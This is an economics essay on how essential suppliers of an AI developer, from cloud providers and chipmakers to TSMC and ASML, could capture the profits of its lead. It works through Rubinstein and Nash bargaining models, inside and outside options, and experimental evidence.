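# The bargaining power of essential suppliers against a leading AI developer

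## Who supplies a leading AI developer, and what is being divided

Bargaining power is the ability of one party to a deal to get a large share of the value it creates. Textbook cases have two parties, such as a union and an employer or the buyer and seller of a house. A company that trains the most capable AI models depends on a chain of suppliers. It needs computing capacity ("compute") on a scale that few firms can provide. Those firms need chips that one manufacturer makes almost alone, and that manufacturer needs machines that only one company sells. If the developer's lead becomes very profitable, each of these suppliers can ask for part of the profit. Estimating how much each could get requires both bargaining theory and facts about who can replace whom, and how fast.

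A leading developer is a firm whose best model is more capable than any other developer's. The lead may be small, and it may not last. OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model in 2023. About a year later, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4, and the top-ranked model had only about a 55% chance of being preferred to the second when a user compared them (Korinek and Vipra 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence*). First place still changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026.

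A lead is profitable because customers cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. When models are close substitutes, developers undercut one another, and Korinek and Vipra cited observers who thought that 2024 prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Suppliers might hope to share the extra profit that a lead brings.

### From the developer up to the lithography machine

Anthropic's supply commitments are the clearest of any developer's, because it published a prospectus for its planned stock offering in October 2026. By then it had committed to spend between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Its three main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, cloud companies that rent out the computers in their data centres. SpaceX joined them in 2026 with deals for up to $120.5 billion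 of compute through 2029. These four account for at least $389.9 billion of some $475 billion in cloud commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), and smaller firms such as Nscale and Lambda supply part of the rest.

*Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (OECD, 2025) estimates that the three big cloud companies hold over 60% of the global market. A developer can also turn to Oracle, which signed a $300 billion contract with OpenAI, or to specialists such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Nebius. No other stage of the supply chain offers as many alternatives, but these companies may not have a data centre to spare. Anthropic's commitments include $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity that starts only between 2028 and 2031, which suggests that a developer has to book large blocks of capacity years ahead.

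The data centres contain accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for AI GPUs in 2025, according to an estimate cited by the OECD. AMD is its most direct rival. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium respectively, and Broadcom works with Google on the TPU. Switching between chips is slow because developers have written much of their code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming environment, and code tuned for one chip needs rework before it runs well on another. Anthropic uses all four families of chips. It told investors that the software that distributes work among the chips took "years of significant investment to build".

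None of these designers manufactures its own accelerators. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, and nearly always to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC took a record 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to the same research, reported in 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). These figures understate the dependence because they include simple chips that many factories can make. TSMC's management put its share of AI accelerators at 99% in 2024. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit, and chips from its Arizona factory have had to be sent back to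 Taiwan for it.

Replacing TSMC would take years, whether with a new factory or an existing competitor. *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying that a new factory takes two to three years to build. Samsung and Intel already have advanced factories, but a customer would need years to get a chip working on a new manufacturing process and could not know in advance that the result would be as good.

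An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Three companies make it. SK hynix took 50% of the revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, by the rounded estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix had held 58% one quarter earlier. Large orders can apparently move between makers within months, provided that the customer has approved each maker's product, but approval can be delayed. SK hynix had trouble with data signals in HBM4, its current generation, which delayed customer approval and pushed volume production back to the third quarter, according to a TrendForce analysis described in 권's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK hynix in that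 quarter.

ASML, a Dutch company at the top of the chain, makes lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The newest chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML has built a commercial machine that uses it. Nikon and Canon, its two competitors in older kinds of lithography, have no working equivalent, so there is no figure for how long switching suppliers would take.

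Electric power fits this pattern less well. Thousands of companies generate electricity, and a worldwide market share would mean little. But a data centre draws on its local grid, and a developer cannot quickly move a half-built site to another grid. Wei said in Stratechery that cloud companies told him they had started working on their power supply five or six years earlier. By his account, they described TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck in early 2026 and power as under control for the time being.

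Anthropic negotiates with only some of these firms. It has contracts with the cloud companies, and because Google and Amazon also design chips, a contract with either can cover two stages of the chain. It also deals directly with Broadcom, which may provide up to $42 billion of financing. In September 2026 it began leasing data centres to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Its partners in these leases find the land and the power, and the rent is $125.2 billion over five years. Partnerships between developers and cloud companies are well established. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) mapped the ties among 25 companies in the chain and found that these partnerships were the main kind of tie at the developer's end.

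The other suppliers are connected to Anthropic through a series of contracts. SpaceX owns the Nvidia GPUs that it rents to Anthropic. Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC pays ASML for machines. According to Forkast, financing companies arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone buy some of the TPUs from Google and lease them to Anthropic, while Broadcom protects some of the lenders in case the chips lose more value than expected. TSMC therefore has no contract in which it could set a price for Anthropic. Anthropic covers TSMC's charges only through the rent it pays to other firms, after one or more companies in between have bargained over their own share. TSMC can still learn about demand from companies it doesn't sell to directly. Wei said that he had spent three to four months asking customers, and their customers, whether the demand for AI was real.

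### The surplus and the fallbacks

Suppose that a developer would earn 150, after all its other costs, from a year's use of a computing cluster, and that a supplier would spend 50 to provide it. The deal creates 100 of value beyond the cost of supply. That 100 is the surplus, and the price decides who gets it. At a price of 50 the developer keeps everything, and at 150 the supplier does. At 90 the supplier gains 40 and the developer 60. (The numbers are illustrations and do not estimate any actual contract.)

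In the simplest case, one developer and one supplier bargain over a surplus of 100, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Every division from 99–1 to 1–99 leaves both better off than no deal, so these facts alone do not determine the split. A theory of bargaining has to narrow the range by adding something, such as who makes the offers, who is in a hurry, or what each side can do without the other.

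The supplier in this example is essential, meaning that the deal creates no value without its input, because no substitute is available in time. Whether a supplier is essential therefore depends on the buyer's deadline as well as the supplier's technology. If a developer expects its lead to last eighteen months, a second foundry that could deliver in three years does not help it exploit that lead, however good the foundry's chips are. The same foundry would be a good alternative for a buyer planning for the 2030s.

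Inputs are complements if they are worth more together than apart, and perfect complements if they are worth nothing apart. A processor and its high-bandwidth memory are close to perfect complements, because a developer cannot train a model with only one of them. So a deal worth 100 can have several essential suppliers, each able to reduce its value to zero by withholding its input.

Delay hurts some parties more than others. A party's discount rate measures how much less it values a payment for each year of delay. At a discount rate of 10% a year, 100 due in a year is worth about 91 today; at 50%, it is worth about 67. A developer that fears losing its lead may act as if it had the higher rate, while a foundry that expects to be busy for a decade may act as if it had the lower one.

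What a party can fall back on comes in three forms, and ordinary speech tends to run them together:

- An outside option is what a party gets if it leaves the negotiation for good and deals with someone else. If the developer can walk away and sign with another cloud company on terms that would leave it with 30, its outside option is 30.
- An inside option is what a party earns while the negotiation is still unresolved. A developer that goes on selling its existing models during the talks, at a profit of 2 a month, has an inside option of 2 a month.
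- A breakdown payoff is what a party gets if an outside event, and not its own choice, ends the negotiation. Suppose a government bans the export of the chips halfway through the talks. If the supplier can then sell them at home for 20 more than they cost, its breakdown payoff is 20.

Suppliers also have fallbacks, which can be unusually good in this industry. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build their own AI products, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". If Google declines to rent out a cluster, it can run its own models on it. But the three companies also invest in Anthropic and use its models, so a failed negotiation would hurt them as investors and customers.

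### Why a large share or a high price can mislead

Market share is a common but poor measure of bargaining power, because it records what all buyers did in the past, whereas a negotiation depends on what one particular buyer can do next. Nvidia's share of more than 80% probably overstates its hold on Anthropic, which already runs its models on three other families of chips. TSMC's 72.5% share understates its hold. Anthropic can move work from Nvidia GPUs to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, but if TSMC makes 99% of all accelerators, it makes nearly all of the alternatives too, so using several kinds of chips gives Anthropic almost no protection against TSMC. Similarly, an electricity company with a negligible share of its national market can be essential to a data centre that has no other connection to the grid.

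A high price does not prove bargaining power either, because competition among many buyers for a scarce good can raise the price without any haggling. In a simple example, six owners each have one identical cluster to sell, and ten developers each want one. The developers value a cluster at 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 10. Bidding stops between 40 and 50, when four developers have dropped out and six remain. That price may be far above the cost of a cluster, yet no owner has any power over a particular buyer, who could turn to five others. The developer who would have paid 100 pays at most 50 and so keeps at least 50 of the value.

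If the value to that top developer doubles to 200 because it has taken a large lead, the auction price doesn't change, since it is set by the marginal bidders, whose valuations haven't changed. But an essential supplier that negotiates with the leader alone can hold out for part of the increase in the surplus between them. A rough test for actual contracts is therefore whether the leader pays more than a laggard that buys the same thing on the same day. A scarcity price is the same for both, while a price that reflects bargaining power over the leader rises with what the leader stands to gain.

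Scarcity and bargaining power are hard to separate in the 2026 market because both are present. SK hynix had long-term agreements with 14 major customers by October, in a supply-constrained market, according to Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. In December, 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, reported that American cloud companies had finished negotiating multi-year supply agreements and then ordered more server memory. Buyers who order more after settling their contracts are short of memory, whatever their bargaining position. Bargaining power is discussed more openly in TSMC's case. People in the supply chain heard its October earnings call as an increasingly explicit assertion of the leverage its technology and scale give it, according to Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*.

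A dominant position can also cause the scarcity. TSMC's investment was roughly flat for several years after 2021, and Stratechery traces the later chip shortage to that caution. Building too much would leave TSMC with enormous fixed costs, while building too little mostly means forgoing some extra sales, because its customers have nowhere else to go. The essay argues that TSMC would build more if it risked losing those customers to a strong competitor. On this account, TSMC's position can raise the price of compute even if TSMC doesn't bargain hard with anyone. The factories it decided on in 2026 will add little capacity before 2028.

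## How alternating offers split a surplus between two firms

The best-known way to predict how a developer and an essential supplier will divide a surplus of 100 is to ask who loses more from waiting. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) modeled two rational parties who take turns making offers. Under fairly mild conditions, they immediately agree on one particular split.

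### The game and its solution

The developer first proposes a division of the 100. The supplier can accept, which ends the game, or refuse and make its own proposal one round later. A round might last a week or a year. The two firms keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds, and neither firm is bound by its earlier offers. If they never agree, both get nothing.

Suppose the developer threatens to refuse anything below 99. A supplier that believes this should settle for 1, and a developer that believed a similar threat from the supplier should do the same. But suppose the supplier offers 98.5 anyway. If a round lasts a month and the developer's discount rate is 10% a year, 99 next month is worth about 98.2 today, so the developer does better to accept. Rubinstein therefore ruled out empty threats by using subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each party's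 plan to be in its own interest at every stage of the game, including stages that would never come up if everyone kept to the plan.

In a game limited to one round, the proposer can take practically all of the 100, because the other party gains nothing by refusing. With two rounds a year apart and rates of 10%, the supplier could take everything in the second round. That is worth 91 to it today, so the developer has to offer 91 at the start and keeps 9. With three rounds, the developer makes the last offer as well as the first, and it keeps about 92. As the number of rounds grows, the first proposer's share continues to rise and fall, but by smaller amounts, and it settles at about 52.

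Without a last round there is nowhere to begin this backward reasoning. But the game looks the same every time a given party proposes, and that is enough to solve it. Let x be the share that the first proposer keeps whenever it proposes, and y the share that the other party keeps on its own turn. Their discount factors, δ1 and δ2, are the fractions of a payment's value that survive one round of delay. Each party offers just enough to leave the other indifferent between accepting now and waiting for its turn:

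1 − x = δ2 · y

1 − y = δ1 · x

Putting 1 − δ1x in place of y in the first equation gives 1 − x = δ2 − δ1δ2x, and so

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

These offers form the only equilibrium. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let m be the least that the first proposer gets in any equilibrium, and M the most that the other party gets when it proposes. The other party can get at most M next round, so it accepts anything above δ2M now, and m is at least 1 − δ2M. When the other party proposes, the first can refuse and get at least δ1m a round later, so M is at most 1 − δ1m. Together, these limits imply that m is at least x. It is also at most x, because x is itself an equilibrium result. A similar argument shows that the most the first proposer can get is also x.

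Going first is an advantage, though a small one: 52.4 against 47.6 if both firms discount at 10% and make offers a year apart. It vanishes if offers follow each other quickly. Let the developer propose first, let rD and rS be the discount rates of the developer and the supplier, and let a round last a small fraction t of a year. Then δ1 is about 1 − rD·t and δ2 about 1 − rS·t. The top of the formula becomes rS·t and the bottom (rD + rS)·t, so t cancels:

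developer's share = rS / (rS + rD)

supplier's share = rD / (rS + rD)

Equal rates of 10% give each firm 50. If the developer's rate is 30%, the supplier gets 75. (The formula uses continuously compounded rates. If 10% and 30% compound annually, the supplier gets about 73.)

Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so rates of 3% and 1% also give the supplier 75. This result is somewhat suspicious because, at 30% a year, a week's wait costs the developer only about 0.6% of its share, which seems too little to shift a quarter of the surplus.

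### What makes a firm impatient

Outsiders cannot observe a firm's discount rate, but they can often guess what determines it. The most obvious factor is the firm's cost of capital. A developer funded by investors who want 30% a year has reason to discount at 30%, while a profitable supplier that can borrow at 10% does not. A stock offering like the one Anthropic planned in 2026 might lower a developer's discount rate, which in this model would improve its terms with a supplier even if the developer never spent the money. A developer also has reason to hurry if it expects a rival developer to catch up soon.

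An idle factory is a different kind of cost, because its owner loses a fixed sum each month whatever the size of the deal. This cost matters only if the deal would put the factory to work. A foundry with a queue of customers loses little because it can give the slot to the next one, so the shortages of 2026 probably made suppliers more patient. Rubinstein also solved the game for fixed costs and found that the party with the lower cost gets almost everything. If each round costs the supplier 2 and the developer 1, the developer gets all 100 when it proposes first and 99 when the supplier does. The split is less extreme when the two kinds of cost are combined. Suppose both firms discount at 10% a year and the supplier also loses 5 a year on an idle production line. If offers follow in quick succession, adding that loss to the indifference conditions gives the developer 75.

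The effect of chip depreciation on the split depends on who bears the loss. A cloud company that has already bought the chips loses rent and some of their resale value while they stand unused. But if ageing chips make the whole deal less valuable, both firms have a reason to hurry. If the surplus shrinks by 20% a year, for example, both firms' discount rates rise by 20 points. The developer's rate goes from 30% to 50% and the supplier's from 10% to 30%, so the supplier's share falls from 75% to 62.5%. Rapid depreciation of this kind moves the split closer to equal, which helps the less patient firm.

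### Nash's solution, and which fallback belongs in it

John Nash had approached the same problem in 1950 without describing any offers. Nash asked what properties a reasonable division should have. It should waste nothing, and it should treat two parties in identical positions alike. It should not depend on the units in which one measures each party's satisfaction, or utility. And striking out some other possible agreement, one that the parties would not have chosen anyway, should change nothing. Nash proved that only one rule has all these properties. The parties choose the agreement that maximises

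(uS − qS) × (uD − qD)

where uS and uD are the utilities of the supplier and the developer under the agreement, and qS and qD are what they get without one. If both firms simply want more money, each receives its fallback plus half of what remains. With no fallbacks that is 50 each, and with a fallback of 20 for the supplier it is 60 to 40.

Utility in Nash's theory also reflects attitudes to risk, and a party that is more afraid of ending up with nothing gets less. If the developer is risk-averse, perhaps because its survival depends on the deal, and its utility is the square root of the money it receives, the supplier's share rises from 50 percent to about 67 percent.

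In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) connected Nash's solution, which is defined by a list of attractive properties, to haggling. They studied two versions of the alternating-offers game. In one, the parties want to agree because they dislike delay, and in the other, because talks may break down after any refusal. As these pressures become negligible, the result of either game approaches Nash's solution, but the two versions require different fallbacks for calculating it.

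If the firms settle because delay hurts them, q is what each would get if the talks never ended. In the plain game that is zero, but for a firm that earns something during the talks, it is those earnings, called its inside option. Suppose the deal brings in 100 a year, and until the firms sign, the developer earns 20 a year from a stopgap that the deal would replace. With equal discount rates, the developer gets the 20 plus half of the remaining 80, or 60 a year. Unequal discount rates enter as exponents, so the firms maximise (uS − qS)^(1/rS) × (uD − qD)^(1/rD). With zero fallbacks, this gives the supplier a share of rD/(rS + rD), as before.

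If the main worry is that talks may break down, q is what each firm gets if they do. The exponents are then equal because both firms face the same risk. If an export ban would leave the supplier with 20 and the developer with nothing, the supplier gets 60 from an agreement. An outside option does not belong in q in either version, because a firm takes it only by choice.

Actual negotiations involve both delay and a risk of breakdown, and Binmore and colleagues give a formula that covers both in their 1989 survey. If the chance of breakdown is λ per year, a breakdown payoff of b counts as λb/(λ + r), where r is the firm's discount rate. With a 10% annual chance of the export ban and discount rates of 10%, the supplier's breakdown payoff of 20 counts as 10, and it gets 55. With a 1% chance, it gets about 51. So a supplier's fallback after a breakdown gives it much less leverage if a breakdown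 is unlikely.

### Where the premises may fail

In Rubinstein's model, neither party can bind itself in advance to reject certain offers. If the developer could bind itself to refuse anything below 80, the supplier would have to settle for 20. The economist Thomas Schelling doubted that bargainers can often do this, and the 1989 survey follows him. But a supplier that has promised several customers the same price may come close, because lowering it for one developer would reduce its revenue from all of them. If both sides try to commit themselves, they may fail to reach a deal. Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that this can happen when the penalty for backing down is uncertain, and that a larger penalty does not necessarily make it rarer. The right to make offers also matters, since a party that makes all of them has all the bargaining power.

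The model also requires that the firms can divide the surplus finely. If they could split a dollar only into whole cents, and a round of delay cost less than 1%, every division would be an equilibrium again. This hardly matters for contracts worth billions. A shortage of cash is a more serious problem. If the developer can pay at most 30 above the supplier's costs, Nash's solution gives the supplier 30 instead of 50. The supplier might accept shares or later payments to make up the difference, and several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors.

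With three parties, the model may not predict a single division. In an example by Shaked, three players take turns proposing and all must agree. Any division can be an equilibrium unless a round of delay destroys more than half of the value. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that there can also be several equilibria with two players if both players' actions determine what they earn during a disagreement. A cloud company negotiating a renewal is in a similar position if it can choose how well to serve the developer under the old contract.

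### Private information and delay

Full information is probably the least realistic assumption in this industry, because a developer knows better than its suppliers what another cluster would earn. Suppose the surplus is 100 with a probability of 30% and 40 with a probability of 70%, and only the developer knows which. To keep the example simple, suppose also that there are only two offers, a year apart, and the supplier makes both. The annual discount rates are 30% for the developer and 10% for the supplier.

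The supplier could ask for 40 now, and the developer would agree whether it had 100 or 40 at stake. But the supplier does slightly better to ask for 53 now and, if refused, 40 next year. A developer with 100 at stake keeps 47 if it accepts the first offer. If it waits, it keeps 60, which is worth only 46 today, so it accepts. A developer with 40 at stake has to refuse, and the 40 it pays next year is worth 36 to the supplier today. On average the supplier gets 0.3 × 53 + 0.7 × 36, or about 41. In seven cases out of ten the firms sign a year late, although they would have signed at once if the supplier had known the value of the deal.

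Any developer can claim that a cluster is worth little to it. The delay makes the claim believable, because a developer with more at stake would not give up a year to save 13. This works only if the developer loses a lot by waiting. If the supplier could revise its price after a week, a developer with 100 at stake would also hold out for a price of 40, so the supplier could ask for only about 40.3 at first. Private information of this kind therefore explains long delays only where something else slows the offers, such as an annual budget or a board that seldom meets.

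A supplier can also try to find out the value on its own. C.C. Wei's inquiries among TSMC's customers could shorten negotiations as well as guide investment. Anthropic's prospectus gave all its suppliers more information about its finances.

Experiments that Alvin Roth and co-workers ran around 1980 suggest that developers may have good reason to regret revealing how much they stand to gain from a deal (described in Crawford 2013, *Behavioural Economics*). Pairs of subjects divided 100 lottery tickets, each carrying a 1% chance of a prize, typically $20 for one player and $5 for the other. When the $5 player knew both prizes, agreements moved more than halfway from 50 tickets each towards 80 for that player, which would have equalised expected winnings. When only the $20 player knew both, that player usually kept quiet, and agreements clustered around 50–50. A developer with a very profitable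 lead is in a similar position to the $20 player.

Between 8% and 33% of the pairs, depending on the experiment and condition, reached no agreement by the deadline and got nothing. Failure was especially common when both players knew enough to argue for more than one kind of fair split. Bargaining can therefore fail for reasons other than private information about value.

### How people bargain in the laboratory

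Alternating offers are easy to test, because an experimenter can set the discount factors. In *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining* (Ochs and Roth, 1989), the money at stake lost value with every refusal, in some versions faster for one player than for the other. Heggedal and McKay repeated three of the versions with students in Oslo and Copenhagen, who played 250 games of each (*Supplementary information for Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments*, 2024). The first player proposed how to divide 100 points. The table compares the average number of points offered to the second player with the offer that a rational proposer who cared only about money would make.

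| Rounds | Discount factors (first, second player) | Predicted offer | Ochs and Roth, game 1 | Ochs and Roth, game 10 | Heggedal and McKay, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 16 | 46.8 | 43.9 | 43.4 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 40 | 49.1 | 47.8 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 60 | 46.3 | 49.9 | 45.4 |

The predictions range from 16 to 60, but the averages all lie between 42 and 50. In the three-round version, 31 of the 32 players who refused the first offer then proposed a deal that was worth less to them than the offer they had refused. For instance, with a discount factor of 0.4, a player who refuses 43 points and then asks for 70 is asking for the equivalent of 28. Ochs and Roth found the same pattern and concluded that their subjects cared about something besides their own earnings.

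The theory did even worse in a 1990 experiment by Eythan Weg and colleagues that set no fixed limit on the number of rounds than in experiments with two or three rounds, which may be too few to test a theory of unlimited bargaining. Zwick and Mak report in *Gaming with Fairness* that pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels. The theory predicted that the first player would receive 91% when the discount factors were 0.9 for the first player and 0.5 for the second, and 18% when they were reversed. But the average final offers gave the first player more when that player was the less patient one.

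Fixed costs gave a very different result. When one player lost 0.1 shekels a round and the other 2.5, the player with the lower cost often demanded nearly everything and, with experience, generally got it. Zwick and Mak suggest that the difference has to do with the weak player's power to punish, since a weak player can refuse under discounting until both shares have shrunk to almost nothing, while under fixed costs each refusal only widens the gap between the two players.

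A further experiment supports their explanation. Two players bargained over $20, and each round cost one of them $2 and the other 10 cents. In some games a player could quit, in which case neither got any of the money and both still bore their costs. No rational player would quit, so the option should have made no difference. Yet among experienced pairs in which the low-cost player proposed first, that player got at least 80% of the money in 59% of the games without the option to quit and in none of the games with it. A supplier in a strong bargaining position may likewise demand less if it thinks an angry developer could walk away, even at a loss to the developer.

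Patience seems to bring some advantage if the delays are real. In the experiment reported in *Patience Is Power* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2024), each refusal delayed payment by a week for one player and by a month for the other, although the bargaining itself took place in a single session. Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game. The players with the shorter delay did better, but on average by less than 3.5% of the total. About half of the opening proposals were equal splits, and players accepted about 75% of all opening proposals. When everyone had to wait an extra week for any payment, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The subjects seem to have cared mainly about getting money today, whereas a firm's finance department presumably plans further ahead.

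Firms may bargain more as the theory predicts than students do, because they can hire people who have done the calculation. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) tracked which information subjects looked up and found that few reasoned back from the last round. Subjects offered robots only a little less than they offered people, so fairness cannot fully explain their generous offers. When subjects who had learned to reason backwards bargained with others who had not, offers moved about halfway to the equilibrium. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson, 2007) also found that learning mattered, and that subjects were biased against accepting unequal offers.

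Zwick and Mak conclude that settlements usually fall between the theoretical split and an equal one. If so, a supplier with a 10% discount rate facing a developer with a 30% rate should expect between 50% and 75% of the surplus. A more precise prediction is hard to make. Rubinstein has written that the model was never meant to have predictive power, and he compares economic models to fables.

*Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) studied haggling in more than 25 million eBay listings, where the sums are tiny compared with those between an AI developer and its essential suppliers. Buyers and sellers in a stronger position typically got better prices, as the theory would suggest. But people also tended to split the difference between the last two offers, and only about a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement.

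## What each side can do without the other

In the basic alternating-offers game, both firms get nothing unless they agree. In practice, a supplier with a cluster to rent can usually find another tenant, and a developer can sometimes find another supplier. An alternative can improve a firm's terms even if the firm never uses it. But its effect depends on whether the firm would have to end the talks to use it, and a fairly good alternative may have no effect.

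### When an outside option changes the split

Suppose the leader and the supplier are equally patient and would split the surplus of 100 evenly. Then another developer offers the supplier terms worth 30. The supplier could threaten to accept them unless the leader gives it more than 50, but the leader has no reason to believe this, because the supplier would be giving up 50 to get 30. Now suppose the other offer is worth 60. The supplier would leave for that, so the leader has to match it but doesn't have to offer more, and the supplier gets 60.

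Under what economists call the outside option principle, a party's option to leave affects the split only if it is worth more than the party would get without it. The party then gets exactly what the option is worth. Shaked and Sutton established the principle in 1984 for an employer who could replace a worker with an unemployed one, but only after a delay.

The algebra needs one change from Rubinstein's game. Let x be the share that the developer keeps when it proposes, y the share that the supplier keeps when it proposes, b the supplier's outside option, and δ the fraction of value that survives a round of delay. A supplier that refuses an offer can either wait for its own turn or leave, so the developer has to match the better of the two:

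1 − x = max(δ · y, b)

1 − y = δ · x

Suppose each round of delay reduces the value by 1%, and b is the share of the value the supplier can get by leaving. If b is 0.3, waiting is worth 49.7 out of 100 to the supplier, so the option to leave for 30 doesn't affect the outcome. If b is 0.6, the supplier could ask for 60.4 on its own turn, which is worth 59.8 after the delay. Leaving for 60 is slightly better, so the developer has to offer 60.

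Without outside options, the two sides need not split the gains equally. If the developer discounts at 30% a year and the supplier at 10%, the supplier gets 75 out of 100 and the developer gets 25. Even an outside option worth 60 would add nothing for the supplier, but one worth 30 would help the developer. A modest alternative therefore does more for a firm in a weak position, and an impatient developer may benefit from a mediocre second source that a patient one could ignore.

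Economists have often used another rule, which gives each party its outside option plus half of what remains. Under that rule, a supplier with an outside option of 30 gets 65, and one with an outside option of 60 gets 80. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, call this rule naive because an outside option does not belong in Nash's formula. Splitting the difference is appropriate for an inside option. It is also appropriate for a breakdown payoff if the risk of breakdown puts much more pressure on the parties than the cost of delay.

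The table shows how much of the 100 the supplier gets from the same fallback in each of its three forms. The developer has no fallback, both firms discount at 10% a year, and in the second row the chance of a breakdown is also 10% a year.

| Form of the supplier's fallback | Fallback worth 30 | Fallback worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 50 | 60 |
| Breakdown payoff | 57.5 | 65 |
| Inside option | 65 | 80 |

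### Income while the talks last

An inside option has more effect because a firm can use it without giving up the deal. Suppose the income each side earns during the talks would be worth 30 today to the supplier and 10 to the developer if the talks never ended. An agreement then adds only 60 to what they already have. Each gets its own income plus half of the 60, so the split is 60 to 40. The supplier does not need to threaten to leave, because it can keep talking and the developer knows that this costs the supplier less.

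The same asset can provide either an outside option or an inside option. Suppose Anthropic wants to rent a cluster that would be worth 30 to Google for running its own models. If Google must commit the cluster to those models permanently, it has an outside option of 30 and still gets 50 in an even bargain. If it can run them month to month and turn the cluster over to Anthropic when the contract is ready, it has an inside option and gets 65. Flexible uses for idle capacity may therefore be worth more in a negotiation than a firm offer from another customer.

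Income directly affects the split only to the extent that the deal would end it. Forlini reported that Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Most of that revenue would continue if Anthropic rented another cluster, so it does not directly affect the split, although it makes waiting easier. In a renewal, however, if the old contract runs out during the talks, the supplier can switch off the chips, and the developer loses the income from them just when it would help most.

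### Who can leave, and when

So far, the supplier could leave after refusing the developer's offer, but not right after the developer refused the supplier's. In *Opting Out*, Shaked compared this arrangement to a bazaar, where a buyer who makes a final offer still hears the seller's next price before getting out of earshot. He compared the alternative to a high-tech market, where a dealer on the telephone can hang up as soon as the other side says no.

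A supplier that can leave when the developer refuses its offer may be able to turn that offer into an ultimatum. Suppose the supplier has an outside option of 60, demands 95 and says it will leave if the developer refuses. Whether it would leave depends on what it expects from another round. If it expects only 60, it is better off leaving at once than waiting for the same amount, so the developer should accept. If it expects 90, it will stay, and the developer can safely refuse. Either expectation can be part of an equilibrium. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) explain in *Bargaining and markets* that the timing of the right to leave therefore matters, and that the model may no longer predict a single division. If the two sides lose little by waiting, the supplier could get anything from 60 to almost 100. An outside option of 30 would still have no effect on the division.

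*On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* finds a similar range for a worker who has received a better offer and can quit after any refusal. If both sides are patient enough, the wage can be anywhere between the outside offer and the entire net surplus. In some equilibria the worker quits, which does not happen in the simpler models.

*Opting out* (2004) compared the two arrangements in an experiment. Theory predicts that the first proposer gets much more in the high-tech market, because the other player cannot gain by threatening to delay. The results broadly supported this prediction.

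Negotiations between firms can resemble either arrangement. If a cloud company wants an answer by Friday because another tenant is waiting, the negotiation seems to resemble a high-tech market. If its sales team would still take the developer's call on Monday, it is closer to a bazaar. Contracts can also set when a party may leave. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), either SpaceX or Anthropic can cancel their compute agreements on 90 days' notice starting in early 2027.

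### Evidence from the laboratory and the labour market

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the outside option principle against splitting the difference. Pairs of subjects took turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank by 10% with each refusal. One player could leave and collect a fixed sum of nothing, £2 or £4, depending on the version. Ignoring the small advantage of going first, the principle predicts that this player gets £3.50 when the option is £2, and £4 when it is £4. Splitting the difference predicts £4.50 and £5.50.

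The principle fit the results better. Agreements stayed close to an equal split when one player had an option worth £2, and gave that player around £4 when the option was worth £4. The £2 result is weak evidence for strategic reasoning, because people in bargaining experiments tend to split equally anyway. The £4 result is stronger evidence, because the player with the option had an obvious argument for more than £4 and generally did not get it. But the subjects may have followed a simpler rule, such as "split equally unless somebody would walk out".

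This result probably also holds for firms when both sides know what the alternative is worth. A procurement department should be at least as able as a student to see that nobody would give up 50 to get 30. Outside the laboratory, though, a supplier seldom knows exactly what the developer could get elsewhere, and the developer can try to make a poor alternative look good.

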